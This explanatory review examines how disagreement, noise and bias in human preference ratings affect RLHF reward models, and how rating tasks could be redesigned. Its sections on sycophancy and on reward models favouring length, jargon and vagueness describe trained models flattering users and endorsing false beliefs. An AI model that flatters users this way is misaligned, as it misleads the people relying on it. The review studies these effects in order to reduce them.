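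In that analysis, differences between raters and between conversations accounted for about 59% of the variation in ratings. The model has no separate term for occasion, so the remaining 41% combines raters' opinions about particular conversations with their wavering from one occasion to the next. It could contain many firm opinions or mostly wavering.

How the researchers combined answers may also have magnified the effect of mistakes. Each rater answered 16 questions about a conversation, and a single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". If a rater who found nothing wrong had a 2% chance of clicking "yes" by mistake on each question, and the mistakes were independent, that rater would rate the conversation unsafe about 28% of the time.

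Trust and safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the 350 conversations. In most of these cases (30% of all conversations), the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". The experts' jobs include writing guidelines for raters, so they may have noticed dangers that others missed, or applied a stricter company standard that the public doesn't share. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences of belief from errors, poor task design and bad items.

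### Disagreement in RLHF data

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets made for RLHF. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

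The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes to them. A pair could have several causes, and these were among the most common:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
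| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

In one study, researchers concluded that most of the disagreements they examined came from individual preferences rather than rater error. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. One person might want the detail and another a quick reply.

But the researchers inferred these causes from the texts without asking the raters. Two answers to the same question often differ in length even when all the raters prefer the same one. To show that length causes disagreement, the researchers would have to find that length differences are larger or more common in pairs that divide raters than in other pairs. Disagreement over an unclear request also need not reflect a difference in taste, since the raters might agree if they knew what the user wanted. And without repeated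 judgments, nobody can tell whether the rater who preferred the 356-word answer would choose it again.

Raters sometimes disagree about whether two answers differ enough to pick a winner. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, the five remaining raters compared 120 pairs of answers and had an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of the cases where two raters disagreed, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. These raters may have differed less in taste than in how large a difference they required before picking a winner.

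### Predicting what each rater will say

If raters' differences are lasting, a program should be able to learn them. The 2025 Learning With Disagreements shared task, a research competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), included a test of this. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for four datasets, on sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. Teams could predict how the labels would divide on each item, how each rater would label it, or both.

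The best system's predictions of individual sarcasm ratings were off by an average of 16% of the scale, compared with 24% for always guessing the most common rating. On irony, where each label was yes or no, it was wrong 29% of the time, compared with 32% for always guessing the more common label, and no other team did significantly better than guessing. The winning team found that examples of a rater's earlier labels helped a lot, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, using a different kind of model, did get better results with demographic details, especially nationality and ethnicity.

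Raters therefore have individual patterns that a few demographic categories capture poorly. These patterns may reflect habit rather than opinion, since a rater who always clicks the middle of the scale or always picks the longer answer is very easy to predict. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show whether the systems could predict a new rater.

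Chew and colleagues looked for lasting patterns in the sentence dataset VariErr, which has an unusual second round. Four raters labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their labels. Two months later, they judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense, without knowing who had written it. They approved about 90%, although their original labels had agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.31 to 0.41 according to *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026). Raters can evidently accept a label they would not have chosen.

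The researchers estimated how much the approvals varied with four factors:

| Source of variation in approvals | Variance |
|---|---|
| How strict the judge was | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The particular pairing of judge and original rater | 0.23 |
| Who had written the label | 0.02 |

The researchers conclude that VariErr fits individual truths better than a single shared truth. This is doubtful by their own criteria. They had said that individual truths would make the last two sources of variation much larger than the item, but here the item accounts for about four times as much variation as the pairing. Most of the support comes from differences in strictness, and a rater who rejects more of everything may not understand any sentence differently. With only four raters, the estimates are imprecise. The researchers caution that consistent pairings could come from a shared rule of thumb,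 the same training examples or differences in expertise.

### Plurality or failed measurement

The best argument for treating raters' disagreements as legitimate differences of opinion is that they follow patterns. Raters' judgments vary with their beliefs about racism, and programs can partly predict those judgments from past labels. A developer who keeps only the majority's label discards this information and may repeatedly overrule the same people.

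The evidence for measurement failure comes from repeated ratings. On Abercrombie's contested items, more than three quarters of the disagreement between raters was no greater than individual raters' disagreement with their own earlier ratings. The inconsistent scores that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM also support this explanation. These results don't refute the evidence of lasting differences between raters, since even a small lasting part of the disagreement can correlate strongly with beliefs after averaging. But they make it unsafe to assume that most disagreement in RLHF data reflects raters' values. A developer could measure the lasting share with a few hundred pairs of answers and the same raters throughout. Each addition to the ordinary rating task would test a different explanation for the disagreement.

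| Addition | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Raters judge the same pairs again weeks later, with no penalty for changing an answer | Instability: raters often contradict themselves |
| Half the raters get a precise definition of "better" | Different readings: they agree more than the other half |
| Half see a prompt with the missing details filled in | Ambiguous items: they agree more than the other half |
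| Raters learn of a factual error they may have missed | Slips: they correct their own labels |
| The software randomly changes the order or a suggested label | Habit or anchoring: answers follow the change |
| Raters answer questions about their values on a separate day | Differences of value: the answers predict their choices |

The second and third tests need care, because a definition can also impose the developer's view on raters. If raters agree more after reading that "better" means "safer", some may have set aside their own preference for informative answers. The developer could ask raters afterwards which answer they would want for themselves.

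Disagreement that remains after all these tests is probably a lasting difference in what raters want or believe. Whether that difference is legitimate depends on the question. If two pharmacists consistently disagree about the maximum safe dose of a drug, at least one is wrong, and the developer should find out who. But people who consistently disagree about whether an AI system should joke about the drug's side effects may all be reporting their preferences accurately.

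## What a reward model learns from distorted ratings

Few developers run the tests that would separate a rater's lasting opinion from a slip, a habit or a suggested answer, so these distortions stay in the training labels. Training mostly averages out some distortions and amplifies others.

### How a shift in the labels reaches the scores

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write the probability of a label as an average over the states raters are in when they judge. With β at 1,

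P(A preferred to B) = sum over states s of [share of labels made in s × 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_s(A) − r_s(B))))]

Here r_s(A) is the score that A has for a rater in state s. The paper is about stress, but the formula covers any condition that changes judgments, such as having just seen a suggested label or hoping for an agreement bonus.

Suppose responses A and B are equally good, so raters normally choose A half the time. A fifth of the labels come from raters in a state that raises their chance of choosing A to 0.65. Overall, raters choose A with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.65, or 0.53. The reward model learns only from this average, and the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 0.53/0.47, about 0.12. If another fifth of the labels came from raters in a state that lowered their chance of choosing A to 0.35, the two shifts would cancel and the gap would be zero.

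Averaging doesn't remove the gap of 0.12, even if the raters are independent, because they share the bias. Correlation between raters is a separate problem, which makes the average less precise but doesn't bias it. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is an illustration, since nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

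### How policy training enlarges a small gap

A gap of 0.12 looks harmless, but the developer then trains the language model to score well. Under the usual objective, with weight λ on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result is

new odds of A against B = old odds × e^(gap/λ)

If the starting model was equally likely to produce A or B, the gap of 0.12 has these effects:

| Penalty weight λ | Odds of A against B | A's share of the two |
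|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 to 1 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 to 1 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 to 1 | 92% |

When λ is 1, the trained model produces A about as often as raters chose it, but when λ is 0.05, it almost always produces A even if raters only slightly preferred it.

The same multiplication applies to real differences in quality. If raters prefer one answer 60% of the time for good reasons, the gap is about 0.41, and with λ at 0.05 its odds rise more than 3,000-fold. A distortion of 0.12 in the other direction would hardly matter. Small distortions therefore decide the outcome mainly when the answers are of similar quality, which is also when raters are most likely to lack a firm view. Real training departs from the formula because one reward model has to fit many pairs at once and developers usually stop before the optimum.

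### The hypothesis about stressed raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that raters under sustained strain come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and put off practical advice. They have no data on this yet. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent and abusive material, and much less is known about strain among people who compare AI answers.

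A proposed audit would measure these comforting features in models' answers to 200 prompts, on topics such as grief, loneliness and neutral facts. A planned pilot, on three versions of an open model called Tulu 3, would check only whether the measurements work. Even a clear pattern would not show that raters' stress caused it, because a company may have made its model warm on purpose. A direct test would need records of what each rater had seen and for how long, which only the companies and their contractors hold. Testing the reward model on new labels from the same strained raters would not reveal the shift either, because those labels would contain it too.

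### Random errors do less damage

Swapping a fifth of all labels at random lowers a preference of 0.73 for A to about 0.64 and the score gap from 1 to 0.57, but A stays ahead. Random swaps shrink the gap but don't reverse it at rates below 50%, and at 50% they eliminate it.

Wu, whose experiment with swapped choices appears above, tested this on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, after randomly swapping between 0 and 50% of the labels. The margin, which is the average score difference between chosen and rejected answers, halved when 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. These errors came on top of whatever errors the dataset already had. Accuracy on 8,552 untouched pairs moved much less, as the results for the smaller model show:

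| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

At 30%, one choice in five changed, but many of these changes turned wrong choices into right ones, so most of the disturbance didn't show up in the accuracy figure.

Halving every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged and has the same effect on policy training as doubling λ, so Wu overstates the harm by treating the halved margin as a halved signal. The best-of-N test is more informative because it depends only on rankings. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 answers, used a corrupted reward model to pick the highest-scoring of the first N, and scored the pick with the uncorrupted reward model. The improvement over a random pick was 0.335 points with clean labels, shrank as corruption rose and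 was effectively zero at 50%. However, the uncorrupted model is an imperfect measure of quality because its scores would reflect any bias the original raters shared.

The highest score from every corrupted model also rose as N grew. It could not have fallen, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. The rise is still a useful warning to anyone who monitors training by watching the reward, which can go up even when the reward model is corrupted.

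Wu also swapped 30% of labels selectively. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact, while swapping them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it and changed the smaller model's choice on 40% of test pairs. This is worrying because raters waver on close pairs. But the experiment reversed every close label, whereas raters with no view would get only about half of them wrong.

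Other robustness tests also use errors without a consistent direction. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random Bradley-Terry noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the predicted scaling trend still held, with a slightly looser fit. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) includes what it calls "systematic shift noise", but this moves the recorded strength of a preference one step up or down with equal probability. A reward model could pass both tests and still learn the persistent shift from 0.50 to 0.53.

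### When a leaning towards agreement becomes flattery

One such shift would occur if raters favoured answers that agree with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Let g be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it, and let r be the answer's score. Then

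change in the rate of agreement = Cov(g, e^(r/λ)) / average of e^(r/λ)

Both the covariance and the average are over the starting model's own answers. Flattery increases exactly when agreeing answers tend to get larger weights e^(r/λ). With a heavy penalty (a large λ), this condition reduces to agreeing answers scoring higher on average than corrections.

Suppose the starting model endorses a false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreeing answers 0.12 higher than otherwise equivalent corrections. With λ at 0.05, training raises the rate to 73%. A starting model that agrees only 1% of the time would end up at 10%, and one that never agrees would not change. The same labels can therefore produce very different amounts of flattery, depending on how often the model agreed before training.

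Stronger optimisation can reduce flattery. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while one correction in ten is brilliant and scores 5, and the other corrections score 0. With λ at 5, training slightly increases agreement because agreeing answers have the higher average score. With λ at 1, optimisation is stronger and favours the brilliant corrections enough that agreement falls.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the condition back to raters. If the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the raters' choices, agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections when the average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction is positive. That average can be negative even when raters choose agreement more than half the time. If nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time, raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons.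 But the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the corrections score higher on average.

The researchers tested how often public reward models meet the condition, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with the reward models. Agreeing answers received higher average scores on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As the theory predicts, raising N in best-of-N selection increased flattery on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

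The model that wrote the agreeing answers was told to support the user, so those answers may also have sounded more encouraging, and the reward models may have favoured that tone. The experiment shows what happens once a reward model favours agreement, but it does not show how that preference arose, because it did not examine any raters' labels. The researchers conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they may share the mistake.

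### Length, structure, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared how reward models and people judged the same pairs of answers. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add one feature, such as jargon, and then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so both answers in each pair were GPT-4o rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four public reward models scored them.

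| Added feature | Reward models scored this version higher | Human majority preferred this version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Structure, such as lists | 89.5% | About the same |

The reward models also scored the vaguer answer higher in about 61% of pairs, and over half of their choices on vagueness and on jargon conflicted with the human majority. Across all five features, including flattery, they conflicted in 39.4% of cases. On flattery, the reward models favoured the agreeable version slightly less often than people did, while AI judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

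Some of the conflict reflects unstable human verdicts. The paper counts a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three people tossing coins would average 75% on that measure, and the raters reached 72% on length and 74% on flattery. A reward model can hardly match a majority that another three people might reverse. Agreement on vagueness was much higher, at 86%, but those judges were three of the researchers, who knew what the study was testing.

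The training data suggest how a reward model could learn to reward something people dislike. All four models were trained on Skywork, a collection of preference datasets. When only one answer in a Skywork pair contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time, and for structure the figure was 65.5%. Yet people rejected most of the jargon the researchers added. In ordinary answers, technical terms often come with real knowledge, so labels that reward the knowledge also reward the terms, even though the raters may never have liked jargon. Across the five features, the average correlation with preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

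### What raters caused and what training added

A trained model may flatter its users because raters preferred flattering answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) supports this explanation. In the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred, although raters also favored truthful answers. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

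But agreement is often the right response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They compared HH-RLHF with Chatbot Arena, where users of a public site vote on answers, and Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

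| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

These results are evidence against the idea that raters generally prefer flattery. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is a serious exception. It may arise because people there vote on replies to their own opinions, as the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues would predict. But the three datasets differ in their prompts and instructions, so comparing them can't show whether this is the cause.

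Training can amplify a weak preference. In Community Alignment, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 15.8% of comparisons and less agreeable in 14.3%. If the answers differed only in agreeableness, those figures would correspond to a score gap of about 0.1, which training with λ at 0.05 would turn into a sevenfold increase in the odds of the more agreeable answer. But the answers also differ in other ways, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these labels to measure the effect.

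The researchers did show that training can add flattery without any human raters. They had an AI judge score answers under written criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small Llama model on the scores. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps, models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained towards the opposite values and 37.9% for a neutral baseline. The effect is small, and they had picked values likely to produce it. With randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

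A reward model also inherits leanings from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preferences. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom". The preference data can't explain that difference, because both models were trained on the same data. When the researchers trained their own pairs of reward models, more labels narrowed the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mostly close it. They tested single words, so the size of the effect on full answers is less certain.

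Wu's corrupted models show a similar pattern for length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. With 50% swapped, the labels contained no information about quality or length, but longer answers still tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. A reward model's preference for long answers is therefore weak evidence that its raters preferred them.

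None of these studies measures both a distortion in raters and its effect on a trained model. A developer could measure both by collecting two sets of labels for the same pairs, one with suggested labels on the screen and one without, and training the same starting model on each. Any difference between the resulting models that is consistent over several training runs would come from the suggestions. Training a third copy on randomly assigned labels would show which leanings appear without any information from raters.

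## Changing how ratings are collected

Developers often can't tell a habit from an opinion once the labels are in, but they can redesign the rating task before collecting any. Two inexpensive changes, already mentioned, are to give each rater a separate random order, which keeps sequence effects from becoming a shared bias, and to use payment rules that don't reward conformity. Most other remedies take more of the raters' time, so their value depends on which influence they detect or reduce.

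### Repeated and reworded items

Asking raters to judge the same item more than once measures their consistency, which helps detect non-attitudes. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) notes that most preference surveys in AI omit such checks, although psychologists expect them. Some projects repeat too few items to learn much. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), for example, repeated only three per rater.

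The number of repeats a project needs follows from a standard formula:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected share of repeats on which raters give the same answer, and d is the margin of error at 95% confidence. If p is 0.75, close to what Abercrombie and colleagues found, a margin of 3 percentage points takes about 800 repeats. But the formula treats every repeat as independent, whereas a careless rater will fail many of them. To allow for this, statisticians multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per rater and ρ is the correlation between one rater's results. With an illustrative ρ of 0.05, a project of 10,000 labels would need these repeats:

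| Raters sharing the work | Repeats for a margin of 5 points | Repeats for a margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 (8 each) | 3,800 (76 each) |
| 100 | 400 (4 each) | 1,300 (13 each) |
| 200 | 400 (2 each) | 1,000 (5 each) |

A developer could use 4% of the labels for repeats and estimate raters' overall consistency to within 5 percentage points. Estimates for individuals would be much less precise, since eight repeats from one rater leave a margin of error of about 30 points. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a project on robots' social behaviour, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for every participant and gives more weight to those who answer consistently. Twenty yes-or-no repeats would leave a margin of 19 points, although the project gets more data by scoring several possible actions in each scenario. Weighting also favours raters with a fixed habit, such as always picking the longer answer,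 and more repeats can't fix this.

Developers learn more from asking raters to score the same item twice if they also change something that shouldn't affect the score. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters saw some pairs of AI responses again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order. Every new score was within one point of the old one on a five-point scale. Random answers would be that close 52% of the time, so the raters were more consistent than chance, but on a preference scale a one-point change can turn a slight preference into a tie.

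*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes judgments that change through reflection, which an AI system should follow, from those that change because the rater is tired or distracted. When a rater answers the same question differently the second time, a developer could show them both answers and ask which one they stand by, although some raters would simply defend the latest.

Rewording an item tests for constructed preferences. It takes more work than repeating an item, because someone has to write the second version and judge whether it means the same thing. People can reasonably dispute that judgment, as with the two prompts about a nuclear reactor.

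### Ties and "no opinion"

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) observes that annotation guidelines typically exclude ties. Raters with no preference therefore still have to pick a winner. When people can declare a tie, they often do. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with ties, found that ties made up 29.4% of votes in a public Chatbot Arena dataset.

If 50 of 100 raters prefer A, 20 prefer B and 30 see no difference, the score gap a developer fits between A and B depends on how those 30 responses are handled.

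| Treatment of the 30 raters | Fitted gap in favour of A |
|---|---|
| The developer drops them | 0.92 |
| They have to choose, and toss a coin | 0.62 |
| They have to choose, and pick the longer answer, which is B | 0 |
| They declare a tie, and the developer fits a model with ties | 0.69 |

The last row uses an extended Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that A wins outright is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + θe^r(B)). θ sets how large a difference raters need before they pick a winner. A gap of 0.69 between r(A) and r(B) and a θ of 2 reproduce the 50, 20 and 30.

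*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that forced choices distort the strength of the preferences a reward model learns. Its analysis assumes that raters settle ties at random, as in the second row. The third row is more worrying, because raters with no other reason to prefer either response can choose by habit. A tie option lets them record that they have no preference instead.

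Some raters will use a "no preference" option too freely. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) reports simulations in which this option narrowed the margins of error but made real differences look smaller, because people also chose it when there was a small difference. A tired rater might also choose it to finish sooner.

Comparing closely matched models still takes many judgments when raters can declare a tie. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of models on Chatbot Arena. Among closely matched pairs, the median tie rate was 21.1%, and telling the two models apart took thousands of judgments no matter how the researchers counted ties.

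Raters should have separate buttons for "about the same" and "no opinion", because only the first is a judgment about the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. A tie can also hide two strong views. *EditReward* (2025) points out that one edited image may follow the instructions better while the other looks better. Developers can keep that information by collecting a separate score for each quality.

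### Confidence ratings

Developers can ask raters how sure they are, or how much better the chosen answer is. In the repeated comparisons from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The percentages imply only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

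Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, had raters mark a range on a scale instead of a single point. This separates how unsure each person is from how far people disagree. Raters' behaviour may also indicate how unsure they are, without an extra question. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found more disagreement among raters who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice, and its researchers interpret this switching as indecision.

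Raters' low confidence can help a developer find weak preferences. But Schroeder and colleagues' experiment with suggestions from GPT-4 showed that raters can be highly confident and still share a bias.

### Training raters to fit the model

Most remedies try to bring the data closer to what raters think. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead tried to make raters choose the way the learning algorithm assumes they do. Their participants compared short routes in a driving game where each move loses a point, a coin earns one, and reaching the destination earns 50.

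Suppose a car starts five moves from the destination, so the best possible total is 45. One route uses three moves to collect two coins and ends six moves away. The other drives three moves straight towards the destination and ends two moves away. People could compare the routes in two ways:

- **Partial return** is the sum of the points so far. The coin route has −1 and the direct route −3, so the coin route is better.
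- **Regret** is the best possible total from the start minus the best total still possible after the route. The coin route can still reach 43, so its regret is 2. The direct route can still reach 45, so its regret is 0 and it is better.

Most RLHF algorithms assume that people compare partial returns. If raters actually judge by regret, an algorithm trained on their choices may assign coins too low a value.

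The researchers taught all participants the points system, then tested three interventions. The first displayed each route's partial return or regret beside it. A real project couldn't do this because it would need to know the scores already. The second trained people to calculate and apply one of the two quantities, with feedback on practice pairs. The third only replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

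The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended rule. One version of the training experiment taught the rule in the driving game and then collected choices in a space game with different points.

| Intervention | Intended rule | People (intervention, control) | Control group's match | Intervention group's match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
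| Showing the quantity | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

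In the original game, showing people the quantities had a clear effect, and so did training. Changing the question moved people towards partial return but not towards regret. In a further experiment, with random tunnels and ten people per group, neither new question significantly moved people towards its intended rule.

Training in regret did not carry over to the space game. The researchers suspect fatigue, since people trained in regret found it harder to focus than those trained in partial return. But their average difficulty was still low, at 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. The control group already matched regret 73% of the time, so there was also less room for improvement.

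The significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence. In the training and question experiments, ten or fewer people per group made about 50 choices each, and the tests treat those choices as separate observations. The researchers also excluded people who failed a comprehension check or chose a disastrous route. In the first training experiment, this removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret, so the people left in the two groups may have differed in more than their training.

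Getting raters to follow the rule more closely usually helped the algorithm learn a reward function, meaning a set of points for the game, that led to near-optimal driving. The exception was training in partial return in the original game, where the learned rewards were worse than the control group's even though people followed the rule more closely. The researchers attribute this to a known difficulty in recovering rewards from partial returns. A developer should test the resulting system as well as measure how often raters follow the rule.

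One objection to this training is that developers should fit the algorithm to people instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they leave a person's underlying reward function alone and change only how the person turns it into a choice. A developer might similarly ask for temperatures in Celsius because the software uses that scale. They also argue that the training did more than improve people's understanding of the game, because better understanding should have improved the fit to both rules, whereas each group's choices fitted its own rule best.

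The reply works for a game whose points the experimenters set, but it is less convincing for RLHF, where nobody gives raters a reward function and training could change what they value. The trained participants were no longer answering a question about preference. Those in the partial-return group were asked "which path has the highest score so far?" They also doubted the rule, averaging 4.2 out of 7 when asked how often they agreed that the higher score so far marked the better path, compared with 6.3 for the equivalent question about regret. Labels from such raters may help recover known rewards, but they would be poor evidence of what the raters wanted.

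The method also matters less for ordinary comparisons of single answers, where the two rules mostly give the same result. It is more relevant to long conversations or tasks with many steps, where an AI system can make a good decision and still get a bad result by chance. Training took people about twice as long as the control task, while asking a new question adds almost no time.

### Group discussion

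Discussion among raters can expose a misreading or a missing fact, but it also gives them a chance to conform. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, found that discussion can make answers more accurate. On a subjective item, greater agreement after discussion is harder to interpret.

Chen and Zhang measured agreement and individual certainty separately. They paid 40 people $20 each to spend an hour discussing disputed items and writing guidelines. This produced 11 guidelines, at a cost of about $73 each. Under one of them, statements about policies rather than people are not toxic. New raters, 25 in each condition, then used the guidelines to judge how similar two words were or how toxic a comment was.

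With the guidelines, disagreement on the most disputed tenth of items fell by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments, but each of those tenths contained only five items. Disagreement on items chosen for being disputed also tends to fall when new people rate them, although it didn't fall significantly when new raters got extra context instead of the guidelines. Across all items, the guidelines had no significant effect. Although raters agreed more on the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines made individual raters less certain, perhaps by giving them more meanings to consider.

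Extra context worked better than discussion for ambiguous items. When raters saw the comment a post was replying to, or a sentence using the word they were rating, their uncertainty about the most ambiguous tenth of items fell by 21 to 26%. Discussion therefore makes more sense for items where each rater is sure but the raters disagree.

Two other projects show why agreement after training or discussion is weak evidence that ratings are reliable. In *DeliChess* (2026), 12 trainees labelled lines from conversations about chess puzzles, saw the reference labels and revised their work. Their agreement with the reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3%, but the researchers warn that the higher figure shows how trainees responded to feedback, not how reliably they would label on their own. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new rater saw stigma in 66.7%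 of items, while two raters who had worked on earlier rounds saw it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The returning raters may have learned to judge stigma better, or only to judge it in the same way as each other.

None of these projects had raters repeat their judgments weeks later to see whether discussion had made those judgments more stable. A developer could do that and also have two separate groups discuss the same items. If each group becomes more consistent while the two groups' ratings diverge, the discussions are probably creating conventions specific to each group.

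Simulated discussion is not yet a substitute for discussion between experts. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, a 2026 paper, took 336 items on which two experts had disagreed and gave each expert's label to a separate copy of GPT-4o. The copies debated for up to ten rounds and reached the experts' eventual verdict about half the time. If that verdict was always one of the two original labels, picking one of them at random would have done as well.

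### Written reasons

Asking raters to explain themselves should discourage careless clicking, but careful thought doesn't always make preferences more stable. *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) reports five experiments in which people who deliberated about their preferences evaluated things less consistently than people who did not. According to Kellogg Insight (2010), a business school's magazine, people who deliberate over complex information weigh it differently from one time to the next, but deliberation makes no difference when there is little to consider.

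The finding concerns consumer preferences, not ratings of AI answers, and a rater checking a medical dose needs to think. It is more relevant when a rater chooses between two long, competent replies that differ in many ways. Forcing the rater to find reasons for that choice could help create the preference the developer hoped to measure.

Reflection can also make raters disagree more. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) had some raters recall relevant personal experiences before labelling. These raters gave different kinds of reasons for their judgments and disagreed more with one another, but they were no more tentative. They committed to a single reading in 70.8% of their explanations, compared with 64.2% in the control group. A developer might welcome this disagreement when trying to learn what different people think, but not when trying to get a consistent safety label.

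Written reasons are expensive to collect. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) collected justifications that averaged about 100 words. At that length, reasons for 10,000 labels would total a million words, which would take about 420 hours to type at 40 words a minute and cost about $6,250 at $15 an hour. The 32 professional raters in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) found explaining their choices afterwards so tiring that the researchers let them pause after any batch. Wu also found that people can justify choices they didn't make, so a developer would do better to request reasons for only a small sample of labels and use them to find misread instructions.

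### Replacing raters with AI judges

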